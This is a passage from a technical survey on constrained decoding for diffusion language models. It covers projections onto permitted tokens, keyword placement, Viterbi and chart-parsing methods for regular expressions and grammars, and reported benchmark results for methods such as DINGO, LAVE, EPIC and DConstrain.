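- Under the stricter rule with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sampler rescales the other probabilities, which gives (0, 0.8, 0.2).

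All three lead to the same most probable token, but the choice still matters for a continuous sampler. With 32,000 tokens, Euclidean projection, unlike rescaling, would move nearly all of the banned token's 0.5 probability to tokens that previously had almost none. The clean estimate is an average of embeddings, so half its weight would then come from an average over almost the whole vocabulary.

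Because the ban applies to each position separately, a text of 64 tokens needs 64 small projections, with no search over combinations.

But even the stricter rule can fail if the sampler converts the prediction back into vectors before decoding. Suppose tokens a, b and c have embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and the rule bans b. The prediction (0.5, 0, 0.5) satisfies the rule, but its average embedding is 1, the embedding of b, so a nearest-embedding decoder would output b.

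The sampler can avoid this by applying the ban to the probabilities from which it chooses the final tokens. LangFlow, for example, runs its network one last time and picks the most probable token at each position, as Chen and colleagues describe. Deleting b from that last prediction guarantees that b never appears. Deleting it in earlier steps as well lets the sampler adjust the other words.

### A banned phrase

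Now suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", and the rule bans the phrase "very very". Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of "very" at two neighbouring positions. A natural linear rule is

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1.$$

The sum is 2 for the banned phrase and at most 1 for every other pair of tokens. The rule therefore correctly separates permitted strings from forbidden ones and defines a convex set. For a phrase of two different tokens, $p_1$ is the probability of the first token and $p_2$ is that of the second.

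The rule can fail to block the phrase when the predictions still spread probability across several tokens. If the prediction is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) at both positions, the two probabilities of "very" sum to exactly 1, which satisfies the rule. But "very" is the most probable token at both positions, so the decoder outputs "very very". Sampling each position independently would produce the phrase a quarter of the time.

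No convex rule can exclude this prediction and still allow every permitted text. The prediction is the average of "very good", "very bad", "good very" and "bad very", which are all permitted, so every convex set that contains those four texts also contains it. Lowering the limit below 1 would exclude the prediction, but also every text with "very" at either position.

The exact rule is that at least one of the two positions must hold a different token. The allowed set is therefore a union of two sets, one for each position, and the sampler can try both. Suppose the first position has probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the second has (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The probability of "good" is 0.3 below that of "very" at the first position but only 0.1 below it at the second. Changing the second position is therefore the smaller change, and the output is "very good".

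To find the smallest change to a longer text, the sampler has to consider the whole text rather than each pair of positions separately. For example, "very very very" contains the phrase "very very" twice, but changing the middle token removes both copies.

### A required word anywhere

If "refund" may go at any position, the feasible set is a union with one part for each position. The sampler can calculate how much the sample must change to put the word at each position, then choose the position that needs the smallest change. For a single-token word, this takes only one calculation per position.

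In the earlier example of a three-token text made up of "refund" and "ok", suppose the probabilities of "refund" at the three positions are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. To make "refund" the more probable token at one position, the sampler must raise its probability there to just over 0.5. The second position needs the smallest increase, so the output is "ok refund ok".

The convex alternative requires the three probabilities to sum to at least 1, so that the expected number of occurrences of "refund" is at least one. Euclidean projection then adds 0.13 to each probability, giving 0.23, 0.43 and 0.33. The most probable text is still "ok ok ok", and sampling each position independently would leave out "refund" 29% of the time.

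Rules about expected counts can still be useful when occasional failures are acceptable. In *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026) used a small masked diffusion model to write children's stories, with the requirement that each contain at least ten ocean words from a list of 18. At each step, their method multiplies the probability of every ocean word by $e^\lambda$, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. If $e^\lambda = 4$, an ocean word with a probability of 10% rises to 31%. This reweighting is the smallest change to the prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that gives a chosen expected count.

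The sampler increases $\lambda$ when a story falls behind its target and reduces it when the story catches up. In the test, 92.1% of stories reached ten ocean words, compared with 81.9% when $\lambda$ stayed fixed and 0.5% without steering. Tomasi and colleagues recommend rejecting or checking outputs when the rule must hold every time.

Continuous models have mainly used guidance to require or ban words that have no fixed position. Li and colleagues required restaurant reviews to state a given value, such as "Japanese" for the type of food, and 81.2% of Diffusion-LM's samples did so. A left-to-right model fine-tuned for the task reached 89.9% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once. Gulrajani and Hashimoto showed Plaid samples that included "Donald" and left out "Trump", but gave no success rate. In later tests by *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*,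 Plaid's own guidance had an average success rate of 59.4% when words were required at the start, at the end or anywhere.

Trying every position would guarantee that the word appears if the decoder is simple, but it is difficult to choose when to do this. Early in sampling, the word may be almost equally probable at different positions, so the choice of position is close to arbitrary. Later, the rest of the text may have formed without leaving a natural place for the word.

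### Several keywords

With several required words, the cheapest position for one may also be the cheapest for another. Suppose a three-token text must contain "snow" and "car", each a single token, and changing the vectors has these costs:

| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snow" | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| "car" | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Both words require the least change at position 1. If "snow" goes there, the best remaining position for "car" is 2, and the total change is 7. Putting "car" first and "snow" second reduces the total to 4.

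Giving each required keyword its own position at the lowest total cost is an assignment problem, also known as minimum-cost matching. Five keywords can go into 32 positions in about 24 million ways, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. If the sampler projects onto cells, each cost is the squared distance from the position's current vector to the keyword's cell. If it projects onto exact embeddings, each cost is the squared distance to the keyword's embedding minus the squared distance to the nearest embedding, because the position would have moved to the nearest embedding anyway.

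The same method can allow for different forms of a word. The CommonGen benchmark, which *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses to test left-to-right models, requires a sentence containing three to five given words in any inflection, so "drives" and "drove" both count for "drive". If every form is a single token, the method only has to consider the form that requires the smallest change at each position.

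A matching can put the keywords in any order, so it can't enforce a particular order. In *Flexible-length Text Infilling for Discrete Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the order matters but the positions are free. Earlier diffusion models couldn't change the distances between fixed words, so the user had to know in advance how much text belonged in each gap. Their model, DDOT, learns to move the words while it fills in the text.

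In training, DDOT matches each word's final position to a starting position so that the total movement is as small as possible. For the fixed words, this only requires sorting the two lists of positions, which also keeps the words in order. On news sentences and restaurant reviews with a missing block, the best version of DDOT kept all the given words in order every time, while two simpler diffusion methods did so 55% to 67% of the time. With one to six keywords, all the methods succeeded at least 98.8% of the time, so the advantage appears mainly when there are many fixed words. On Python code, DDOT's success rate was only about 11%.

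### Words that span several tokens

A required word of two tokens takes up two neighbouring positions. If "refund" consists of "ref" and "und", the cost of starting it at position 4 is the cost of "ref" at position 4 plus that of "und" at position 5. The sampler can still try every starting position.

Several long words are harder to place because they mustn't overlap, and an ordinary matching can't express that constraint. The problem resembles scheduling jobs of different lengths on one machine, and no known algorithm solves every case quickly. It is still manageable with few keywords. Five words have only 32 subsets, so a program can work through the text from left to right and record, for each subset, the placement so far that changes the text least.

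Rules about words also don't translate directly into rules about token positions. One test in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) requires a sentence whose third-to-last word is "mankind". The token position of "mankind" depends on how many tokens the last two words take up.

A sampler can also combine tokens from different ways of splitting a word. Suppose a model splits its probability equally between two token sequences, "refund" followed by "now" and "re" followed by "fund". Sampling the two positions independently then produces "re" followed by "now" a quarter of the time, which lacks the required word "refund" even though both original sequences contain it.

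To enforce a required word, the sampler can allow only one way of splitting it into tokens. This excludes some valid token sequences but still ensures that the output contains the word. A ban has to cover every split. If the vocabulary contains every piece of "guaranteed", there are $2^9 = 512$ ways to split its ten letters into tokens. Deleting the token "guaranteed" blocks only one of them, and the model may switch to another, such as "guarantee" followed by "d", because the context still favours the word.

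Deleting more tokens soon becomes too strict. Without the token "guarantee", the model can't write that word in the usual way, even though the rule permits it. If the vocabulary includes single letters, the model can still spell out the banned word unless the sampler deletes one of those letters too.

A banned string can also span two harmless tokens. "Extra" followed by "terrestrial" contains "rat", although neither token does. If the user wants to ban only the word "rat", "extraterrestrial" should be allowed, so the sampler must also check for letters on either side. A finite automaton can make these checks if it reads the characters inside each token and carries over any partial match from earlier tokens. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* builds automata that accept every token spelling of a permitted string.

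## Can regular expressions be enforced by exact projection?

Regular expressions can be enforced by exact projection if the decoder scores each position separately. The set of texts that match a regular expression usually isn't convex, but it is easy to search with dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. The distance to a text is a sum over positions, and whether a prefix can be extended to a match depends only on the state a finite automaton reaches after processing it. The search can therefore work through the text from left to right and keep only one candidate per state.

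### The nearest permitted text

For the earlier rule that bans "very very", suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "good" with the embedding 0 and "very" with the embedding 1, and the clean estimate for a three-token text is (0.6, 0.9, 0.6). Every number is closer to 1 than to 0, so decoding each position separately gives "very very very". The automaton for this rule needs two states besides the rejecting one. It is in state V if the last token was "very" and in state G otherwise.

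The nearest permitted text can be found using a graph that has a copy of the automaton's states for each position, with an arrow between neighbouring copies wherever a token moves the automaton from one state to another. Every permitted text is a path from the start state to an accepting state. If the arrow for token $v$ at position $i$ has weight $\|x_i - e_v\|^2$, the total weight of a path is the squared distance from the estimate to that text's embeddings, so the path with the lowest total weight is the projection.

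Let $D_i(s)$ be the cost of the cheapest path that reaches state $s$ after $i$ tokens. It is zero at the start state and infinite elsewhere when $i = 0$, and after that

$$D_i(s') = \min_{s \xrightarrow{v} s'} \left[ D_{i-1}(s) + \|x_i - e_v\|^2 \right],$$

where the minimum covers every state $s$ and token $v$ that lead to $s'$. This is the Viterbi algorithm. For the example it gives:

| Position | Cost of "good" | Cost of "very" | Cheapest path to G | Cheapest path to V |
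|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | "good", 0.36 | "very", 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.01 | "very good", 0.97 | "good very", 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.16 | "good very good", 0.73 | "very good very", 1.13 |

At position 2, "good good" also reaches state G, at a cost of 1.17. The algorithm discards it because any continuation that can follow "good good" can also follow "very good", which has a lower cost. Both states are accepting, so the nearest permitted text is the lower-cost entry in the last row, "good very good". A left-to-right filter would choose "very" first, because it has the lower cost at that position, and would produce "very good very" at a cost of 1.13.

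The work is proportional to the length of the text times the number of transitions. With 64 positions, 100 states and 32,000 tokens, the algorithm examines at most 205 million transitions, however many strings the rule permits. If it can't reach any accepting state at the last position, no text of that length obeys the rule.

The same search works with other costs. If the cost is the squared distance to each token's cell, the search finds the exact projection onto the union of cells, but computing each cost requires solving a small quadratic program. If the cost is $-\log p_i(v)$, where $p_i(v)$ is the predicted probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the search finds the most probable permitted text.

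### Projection as conditioning

The nearest text is a single answer, while a sampler should produce many different ones. It can instead project the model's whole distribution onto the distributions that contain only permitted strings. Let $p$ be the per-position prediction, so that $p(w) = \prod_i p_i(w_i)$, and let $L$ be the set of permitted strings. The aim is to find the distribution $q$ on $L$ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

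$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) = \sum_{w \in L} q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}.$$

Let $Z$ be the total probability that $p$ gives to permitted strings, and assume it isn't zero. Conditioning gives each permitted string the probability $p_L(w) = p(w)/Z$. Substituting $p(w) = Z\,p_L(w)$ into the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q, p_L) - \log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is never negative and is zero only when $q = p_L$. So the projection is exactly the conditioned distribution, and its distance from the prediction is $-\log Z$. This distance is 0.69 if half of the probability is on permitted strings, and 6.9 if only a thousandth is. The order of the two distributions matters, because $\mathrm{KL}(p, q)$ is infinite whenever the model gives a forbidden string any probability.

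In *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, Su and Zhang (2026) use "projection" in this sense, to mean multiplying the prediction by the constraint and rescaling.

The automaton makes $Z$ easy to compute. The method is the same as before, except that it multiplies probabilities along a path and adds them up over paths. Let $\beta_i(s)$ be the probability that the tokens after position $i$ complete a permitted string, given that the automaton is in state $s$. At the end of the text it is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Working backwards,

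$$\beta_{i-1}(s) = \sum_{s \xrightarrow{v} s'} p_i(v)\,\beta_i(s'),$$

and the value at the start state is $Z$. To draw a string, the sampler then goes forwards and chooses each token with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\,\beta_i(s')$, where $s'$ is the state to which the token leads.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, by Dang and Ermon, illustrates the problem with a rule that permits only valid real numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a decimal point may appear at either position, but a sampler that draws the positions independently can produce the invalid string "..".

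Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 at the first position and 0.3 at the second, and gives "." the remaining probability at each. After "1", both tokens complete a valid number, so $\beta_1$ is 1. After ".", only "1" does, so $\beta_1$ is 0.3. Then $Z = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$. The sampler picks "1" first with probability $0.6/0.72 = 0.83$ and "." otherwise. If it picks ".", the second token must be "1".

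| String | Independent draws | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| "1." | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| "11" | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| ".1" | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| ".." | 0.28 | 0 |

The valid strings keep their relative probabilities, which filtering one token at a time wouldn't preserve. A filter would accept either token at the first position and then force "1" after ".", so ".1" would appear 40% of the time instead of 17%.

A matching forward sum, $\alpha_i(s)$, adds up the probabilities of all the prefixes of length $i$ that lead to state $s$. Together, the two sums give the conditioned probability of any token at any position:

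$$\Pr(w_i = v \mid w \in L) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{s \xrightarrow{v} s'} \alpha_{i-1}(s)\, p_i(v)\, \beta_i(s').$$

In the example, the probability of a full stop at the second position falls from 0.7 to $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 1 / 0.72 = 0.58$.

### DINGO: the most probable string

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) brought the Viterbi search to masked diffusion. At each step, it takes the model's prediction for a block of tokens and finds the most probable string that fits the regular expression. It runs the automaton over the characters of every token in advance, so the search can move a whole token at a time. A position that stays masked acts as a wildcard, which can move the automaton to any state that some token could reach.

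The paper tested DINGO on two masked models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The models had to write symbolic expressions as answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with variables in place of numbers. All responses had valid syntax with DINGO, compared with 33% to 61% without constraints. The instruction-tuned LLaDA solved 32% of the problems with DINGO, 27% with a left-to-right filter, and 19% without constraints. The search added 0.14 seconds to a generation time of about 24 seconds.

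The filter did much worse when the output had to be a JSON object matching a given schema, which describes the required fields and their types. For the instruction-tuned Dream, the filter reduced the success rate from 85% to 30%, while DINGO reached 100%. Suresh and colleagues attribute the filter's failures partly to objects left unfinished when the text ended.

DINGO's theorem has the same gap. It guarantees only that the output is the beginning of some permitted string, which suits models that generate text one block at a time. To guarantee a complete permitted string, the search in the last block would have to end in an accepting state. This may be one reason for a weaker result in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, where LLaDA with DINGO satisfied 63.3% of JSON constraints within 64 tokens. It satisfied nearly all of the rules about words, but the text was much less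 fluent.

*DINGO* proves that its method outputs the most probable valid string for each block, but the abstract also describes the method as preserving the model's distribution. In the number example, the method outputs "1." every time. If it preserved the distribution, "11" and ".1" would together make up 42% of the outputs.

### Dang and Ermon's exact sampler

Dang and Ermon replaced the search for the best string with an exact draw from the conditioned distribution. Each denoising step has four parts:

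1. The network predicts a probability for every token at every masked position.
2. The backward sums combine this prediction with the automaton.
3. The sampler draws a complete permitted string.
4. It keeps the tokens at some positions and masks the rest again.

The kept tokens always have a valid completion, because the rest of the drawn string is one. The final text therefore always matches the regular expression, whichever positions the sampler fills first.

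Masked models usually fill the positions where they are most confident first. Dang and Ermon measure confidence with the conditioned token probabilities instead of the original ones, so the regular expression also affects the order in which positions are filled. This made a large difference when the required format was unfamiliar. In one test with calls in Python format, LLaDA's accuracy was 60.1% without constraints, 58.7% with exact draws and the original confidence scores, and 71.4% with exact draws and the conditioned scores.

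The backward sums must be computed one position at a time, which makes poor use of a GPU's parallel hardware. Dang and Ermon shorten the calculation by using a matrix for each position, which holds the total probability of moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying neighbouring matrices gives the totals for pairs of positions, then for groups of four, eight and so on. For 256 positions, this takes eight rounds of multiplication.

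The sampler then draws states from the middle outwards. It chooses the middle state $m$ with probability proportional to $A(s, m)\,B(m, t)$, where $A(s, m)$ is the total for moving from state $s$ to $m$ over the first half of the text and $B(m, t)$ is the total for moving from $m$ to state $t$ over the second half. Once the middle state is known, the two halves are independent, so the sampler can split both at the same time. With eight tokens, it first draws the state after token 4, then the states after tokens 2 and 6, then the remaining states, and finally all eight tokens at once.

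The results have exactly the same distribution as the sequential method's. The matrix products require more total arithmetic, which grows with the cube of the number of states rather than the square, but far fewer consecutive steps. Compared with unconstrained decoding on 200 function-calling problems, the sequential version took 114% longer and the version that works in halves took 4% longer.

### Results on function calls

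BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can turn a request into the correct function call. The automaton enforces the names and argument types in the function's schema. On the part of the benchmark known as BFCL-Live, with calls in JSON format, Dream-7B scored as follows:

| Decoding | Valid without constraint | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
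|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable tokens | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Random sampling | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |

All the constrained outputs were valid. The unconstrained model's valid calls were correct 74% of the time in the first row and 71% in the second, about the same as the constrained model's calls. So the improvement seems to come almost entirely from fixing the format rather than from choosing better functions or arguments.

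The automaton can't detect the remaining errors. When a user asked only to set an air conditioner to cool mode, the constrained model also set the fan to "HIGH". The reference answer was "MID", but the schema allows both. On GSM-Symbolic, where the reasoning is harder than the format, the constraint raised Dream's accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.2% when the model chose the most probable tokens.

The projection is exact only within each step. Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Twist, Don't Tilt* that a series of exact draws can still bias the final distribution. Each step is also exact only if the automaton is deterministic, with one path per string. For SQL queries, a deterministic automaton would have been exponentially large, so Dang and Ermon used a nondeterministic one, which can accept a string by several paths. Every output still obeys the rule, but a string with two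 paths gets twice its proper weight.

### When the automaton is too large

The algorithm's running time depends on the number of states in the automaton, which can be large even for a simple rule. Dang and Ermon's automata for 4 × 4 Sudoku grids had 21 states and enforced only the layout and the given digits. Their automata for SQL typically had about 8,800 states.

JSON objects are a common difficulty because their fields may come in any order. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that an automaton for $k$ required fields needs at least $2^k$ states, because its states must record which fields the text already contains. Twenty fields require more than a million states. Earlier exact decoders, including DINGO and Dang and Ermon's sampler, avoid this by fixing the order of the fields.

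Forcing fields into a fixed order makes the feasible set smaller than the rule requires, so even exact projection can greatly reduce accuracy. DConstrain allows any order. It stores the list of completed fields outside the automaton and computes the next states only when the search reaches them, but finds the same best string and probabilities as a full automaton would. On 2,495 BFCL problems, allowing any order raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 37.3% to 81.6% and LLaDA2.2's from 72.7% to 81.6%. The order requested in the prompt made almost no difference to the unconstrained models, so the forced order caused the lower accuracy.

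### What carries over to continuous models

All these methods choose tokens in a masked model. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* states that DINGO and similar methods don't apply to continuous diffusion. This is true of how they fill masks, but their search needs only a score for each token at each position, which several continuous models, including Plaid, provide.

In the paper's example, the rule permits "cat" and "cut", and the prediction gives "c" a probability of 0.7, "a" 0.3, "u" 0.5 and "t" 0.5 at the relevant positions. The forward sum adds the probabilities of the two words, giving $0.105 + 0.175 = 0.28$. The method uses the gradient of this total probability to guide Plaid, then picks the most probable token at each position separately. Between 68% and 96% of its outputs satisfy the rule, depending on the rule's type.

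Replacing that last choice with a Viterbi search would bring the figure to 100%, as long as a permitted string of the right length exists and the prediction gives it nonzero probability. The sampler already has the automaton and the probabilities, so the network doesn't have to run again. The drawback, as usual with late repairs, is that the other words can no longer adapt to the changed ones.

A sampler could also apply the rule earlier:

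1. Compute the clean estimate or the token probabilities from the noisy state.
2. Find the nearest permitted string, or draw one from the conditioned distribution.
3. Replace the clean estimate with the embeddings of that string.
4. Add noise to reach the next, less noisy state.

After the last step, the sampler outputs the string itself, so no decoding error can make it invalid. This method adds a rule to Li and colleagues' clamping.

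The costs in step 2 should come from the clean estimate because noise can make the wrong token the nearest, as in the toy language. With costs from the noisy state, the Viterbi algorithm would still find the lowest-cost sequence that matches the expression, but that sequence could contain the wrong tokens.

There seems to be no published test of exact projection at any step of continuous text diffusion. Studies of clamping give some idea of what to expect. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that clamping at every step improved quality but greatly reduced diversity, because the sampler settled on one text too early. Randomised clamping matched the unclamped model's diversity and still had better quality. This suggests that drawing a permitted string at random would work better than always taking the nearest one.

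The simplex model of Deschenaux and colleagues would be a natural place to try this, because its sampler already draws a token for every position at every step. It could draw those tokens from the conditioned distribution with no other changes. ELF and LangFlow are less suitable. *GRAFT* (2026) points out that these newer models keep the text as vectors until the last step, so their samplers have no earlier point at which to draw a word. Re-embedding a string partway through might put the models in states that did not occur in training. For ELF, it would also require running the encoder on every new string.

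The last step is easier because the token scores stay fixed while the algorithm compares strings. Hu and colleagues' network computes them from the whole sequence of vectors before the search begins.

CoDAR doesn't provide fixed scores, because Shen and colleagues' left-to-right decoder bases each token's probability partly on the tokens before it. Two prefixes can therefore reach the same automaton state but have different best continuations. In the "very very" example, the algorithm could safely discard "good good" because "very good" scored better and any continuation would change both scores by the same amount. With CoDAR, "good good" might have a much more probable third token, so the search would have to keep every prefix, and the number of prefixes grows exponentially with the length of the text.

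## What changes with context-free grammars and links between distant words?

The Viterbi search is fast when an automaton with few states can track everything in the text so far that affects what can follow. Nested code and data require more memory, as do rules that make one part of a text repeat another. Exact projection is often still possible in these cases, but it may need a different algorithm.

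### Why nesting needs more than an automaton

Suppose an automaton reads "(", "((", "(((" and so on. It has finitely many states, so two of these strings must lead to the same state. If those are the strings with three and five brackets, the automaton processes whatever follows them in the same way. After three closing brackets it must accept both or reject both, although only the first is matched.

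A limit on length removes this obstacle because it leaves only finitely many permitted strings, and an automaton can recognise any finite set of strings, if necessary by giving each string its own path. Often far fewer states are enough. For example, a matched text of 64 tokens never has more than 32 brackets open, so an automaton needs only 34 states to check it, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to 32 and one for strings that have already failed.

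That automaton can be enormous. With both round and square brackets, it must remember the kind of every open bracket, because "([" has to end in "])". Cao and colleagues prove that an automaton for $g$ kinds of bracket, nested at most $d$ deep, needs

$$1 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{d} g^\ell$$

states. There is one for each possible list of open brackets and one for failure. Two kinds of bracket and a depth of 32 require about 8.6 billion states.

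### Finding the nearest nested text

Chart parsing avoids this growth by building up from short stretches of positions instead of reading from left to right. It finds the valid text closest to the sample for each short stretch, then combines these results into longer stretches. This works because the best way to fill the inside of a pair of brackets doesn't depend on what surrounds the pair.

Let $c_i(v)$ be the cost of token $v$ at position $i$, and let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of filling positions $i$ to $j$ with matched brackets. An empty stretch costs nothing, and a stretch of odd length has infinite cost because its brackets can't all match. A matched text is either one pair around a shorter matched text or two matched texts side by side, so

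$$D(i,j) = \min\left\{ \min_{(a,b)} \big[c_i(a) + c_j(b)\big] + D(i{+}1,\,j{-}1),\;\; \min_{i<k<j} \big[D(i,k) + D(k{+}1,\,j)\big] \right\},$$

where $(a,b)$ is either kind of bracket pair.

Suppose a text has four tokens with these costs:

| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| ) | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| [ | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| ] | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

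Choosing the token with the lowest penalty at each position gives "([)]", which is invalid because the pairs cross. The chart starts with stretches of two tokens. The best pair is "()" at positions 1 and 2, with a penalty of 6, "[]" at positions 2 and 3, with 4, and "[]" at positions 3 and 4, with 7. Two pairs side by side would therefore have a total penalty of 13. The alternative is to put an outer pair at positions 1 and 4, which adds 3 for round brackets or 4 for square ones. Round brackets around the inner "[]" give the lowest total, 3 + 4 = 7, for "([])".

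The same calculation works for any context-free grammar, with a separate table for each symbol. This is a weighted version of the CYK algorithm, a standard test of whether a grammar permits a string. Its running time grows with the cube of the text's length, because it checks every stretch of text and every place to split it. For 64 positions there are 43,680 combinations of stretch and split, so a grammar with 1,000 rules needs about 44 million small steps.

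As with the Viterbi search, the text with the lowest total score is the exact projection if the scores are squared distances to the token embeddings. Adding up probabilities instead gives exact conditioning, but only if the grammar gives each string a single parse. If the grammar lets S become SS, for example, "()()()" can split after its first pair or its second, so the sum would count it more than once.

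Real vocabularies make the chart larger. One token may contain two closing brackets, and one keyword may span several tokens, so the algorithm must also handle splits inside tokens.

### Testing one token at a time

Several grammar decoders for masked diffusion solve an easier problem, which is to check whether at least one permitted text still fits the tokens chosen so far. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, by Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, introduced this approach. When the model proposes a token, the decoder inserts it and represents the set of all strings that could result from filling the remaining gaps. For the partial C++ program "int □() { □ 2; }", where boxes mark the gaps, this set contains every string that has the fixed pieces in order with any text between them.

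A finite automaton can recognise those strings. The decoder looks for a string that both the automaton and the grammar accept. It works upwards from single symbols and records facts of the form "this grammar symbol can produce a string that takes the automaton from state $p$ to state $q$". The number of combinations can grow with the cube of the number of states, so the search builds only those it needs. In this example, the decoder could find "int main() {return 2;}" and accept the token. If no such string exists, the decoder rejects the token and gets another from the model.

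After 100 rejections, the decoder stops asking and uses a valid completion that the search has already found. On 164 C++ tasks, with 32 denoising steps for 256 tokens, the results were:

| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, check only | Valid, with fallback | Pass tests, check only | Pass tests, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | 40.5% | 58.7% | 99.4% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamCoder 7B | 11.0% | 19.0% | 99.2% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
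| LLaDA 8B | 13.3% | 36.1% | 99.7% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| DiffuCoder 7B | 39.2% | 54.7% | 99.7% | 13.7% | 14.8% |

With the fallback, nearly every program was valid, and Mündler and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to timeouts. But the fallback hardly increased the number of working programs. For DreamCoder, it raised validity by 80 percentage points but the share of programs that passed their tests by only 0.3 points. The search finds a program that the grammar permits, regardless of how probable it is under the model. The same method reached 100% validity on 272 JSON tasks and at least 99.2% on 167 tasks that required chemical formulas in SMILES notation.

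The check also lets each gap hold a string of any length, regardless of how many masks remain. *Lookahead-then-Verify* shows how this leads to dead ends. A C++ "for" statement needs two semicolons between its brackets, but the check accepts a proposed closing bracket even if it leaves room for only one token. An automaton could count the masks exactly with about one state per position, but the search would then have to cover as many stretches of text as a full chart does.

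LAVE, the method in *Lookahead-then-Verify*, instead uses the model's own predictions. It fills the gaps before the last chosen token with tokens sampled from the model's predictions for each position. It does this ten times and accepts the proposed token if a parser finds that at least one result could begin a valid text. Such a result proves that the gaps can be filled with exactly the number of tokens they have room for. After five failures in a row, LAVE replaces the start of the text with the last sample that passed.

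Ten samples can miss a valid filling. The LAVE paper measures how often this happens by hiding about a fifth of the tokens in the openings of correct C++ programs. Ten samples included a valid filling for 98.1% of these openings with Dream and 97.3% with LLaDA. LAVE therefore sometimes rejects a good token, but a token it accepts always leaves a valid continuation if the output can be long enough.

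With 128 denoising steps, LAVE raised Dream's validity on C++ from 76.2% to 96.0%, compared with 87.6% for Mündler and colleagues' check. Validity reached 99.0% on JSON but was lower on Java (90.9%) and Go (89.3%). Every invalid output had reached the 256-token limit, often because the model was repeating itself. LAVE added about 3% to the running time for JSON, averaged over four models, and about 28% for C++.

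Validity fell when the sampler chose more tokens per step. On JSON, Dream with LAVE produced valid text 100% of the time with 256 steps but 76.3% with 16. When the model chooses tokens together, more of the proposed tokens conflict, so the decoder rejects more.

*EPIC* (Jin and Han, 2026) uses the same test as Mündler and colleagues but makes it faster. It stores the results of splitting text into grammar symbols, because most of the text doesn't change between checks. It avoids a slow step that simplifies the automaton before each check. It also tries to accept several tokens together, first checking them against a looser automaton that accepts every valid text and some invalid ones. If the tokens fail, EPIC tries a smaller group, and it runs the full check only on a group that passes.

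On average, EPIC took about as long as unconstrained decoding, while the older method took 23% longer. The largest gain was for DreamCoder on C++ with 16 steps, where the older method took 3.9 times as long as unconstrained decoding and EPIC took 1.3 times. These averages include runs that finished early because the text was already complete. Validity was about the same as before, since the test hadn't changed.

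Dang and Ermon object that methods based on rejection can't guarantee a valid output within a finite number of attempts, because the model may almost never propose an acceptable token. The C++ results support this, since the check alone left between 41% and 81% of programs invalid. Jin and Han acknowledge the same limitation in EPIC. A fallback can guarantee a valid output, but only by ignoring the model's probabilities.

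These checks also need fixed tokens, which a continuous sampler doesn't have until sampling ends. Chart parsing needs only a score for each token at each position, so it could use the token probabilities of a model such as Plaid.

### Keeping the stack outside the automaton

DConstrain, by Cao and colleagues, chooses all the tokens together. Outside its automaton, it keeps a list of completed fields and a stack of the objects that are still open. The automaton then only has to cover the current part of the JSON schema, not every possible nesting.

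The token "}}" shows why this is useful. The first brace closes an inner object. Whether the second can close the outer object depends on which object that is and whether it has all its required fields. DConstrain computes the effect of "}}" once for each point in the schema, leaving those two facts unspecified. During decoding, it fills them in for the situations that the current text can reach, producing a graph that Viterbi search or exact sampling can use.

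Cao and colleagues compared it with their own adaptations of LAVE and EPIC on the 2,495 function calls from BFCL. With DiffusionGemma and fields in any order, the results were:

| Method | Valid | Correct | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.3% | 76.6% | 168 |
| LAVE | 96.5% | 79.2% | 9.5 |
| EPIC | 88.2% | 74.7% | 6.3 |
| DConstrain | 100% | 81.6% | 104 |

EPIC scores below the unconstrained model because calls that a method fails to finish count as invalid. The speed difference between LAVE and DConstrain was much smaller with LLaDA2.2, at 314 and 387 tokens per second respectively. DiffusionGemma fills blocks of 256 tokens and LLaDA2.2 fills blocks of 32, so independent proposals probably conflict more often in DiffusionGemma.

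A yes-or-no check also doesn't measure how probable the valid endings are. Like the filter in the real-number example, it can therefore change the relative probabilities of the valid texts, as Cao and colleagues point out.

DConstrain's guarantee covers only the schemas it can process. On JSONSchemaBench, a collection of more varied schemas, it could process 81% to 83% of them, depending on the tokenizer. Most failures with the LLaDA2.2 tokenizer came from schema features that DConstrain doesn't support.

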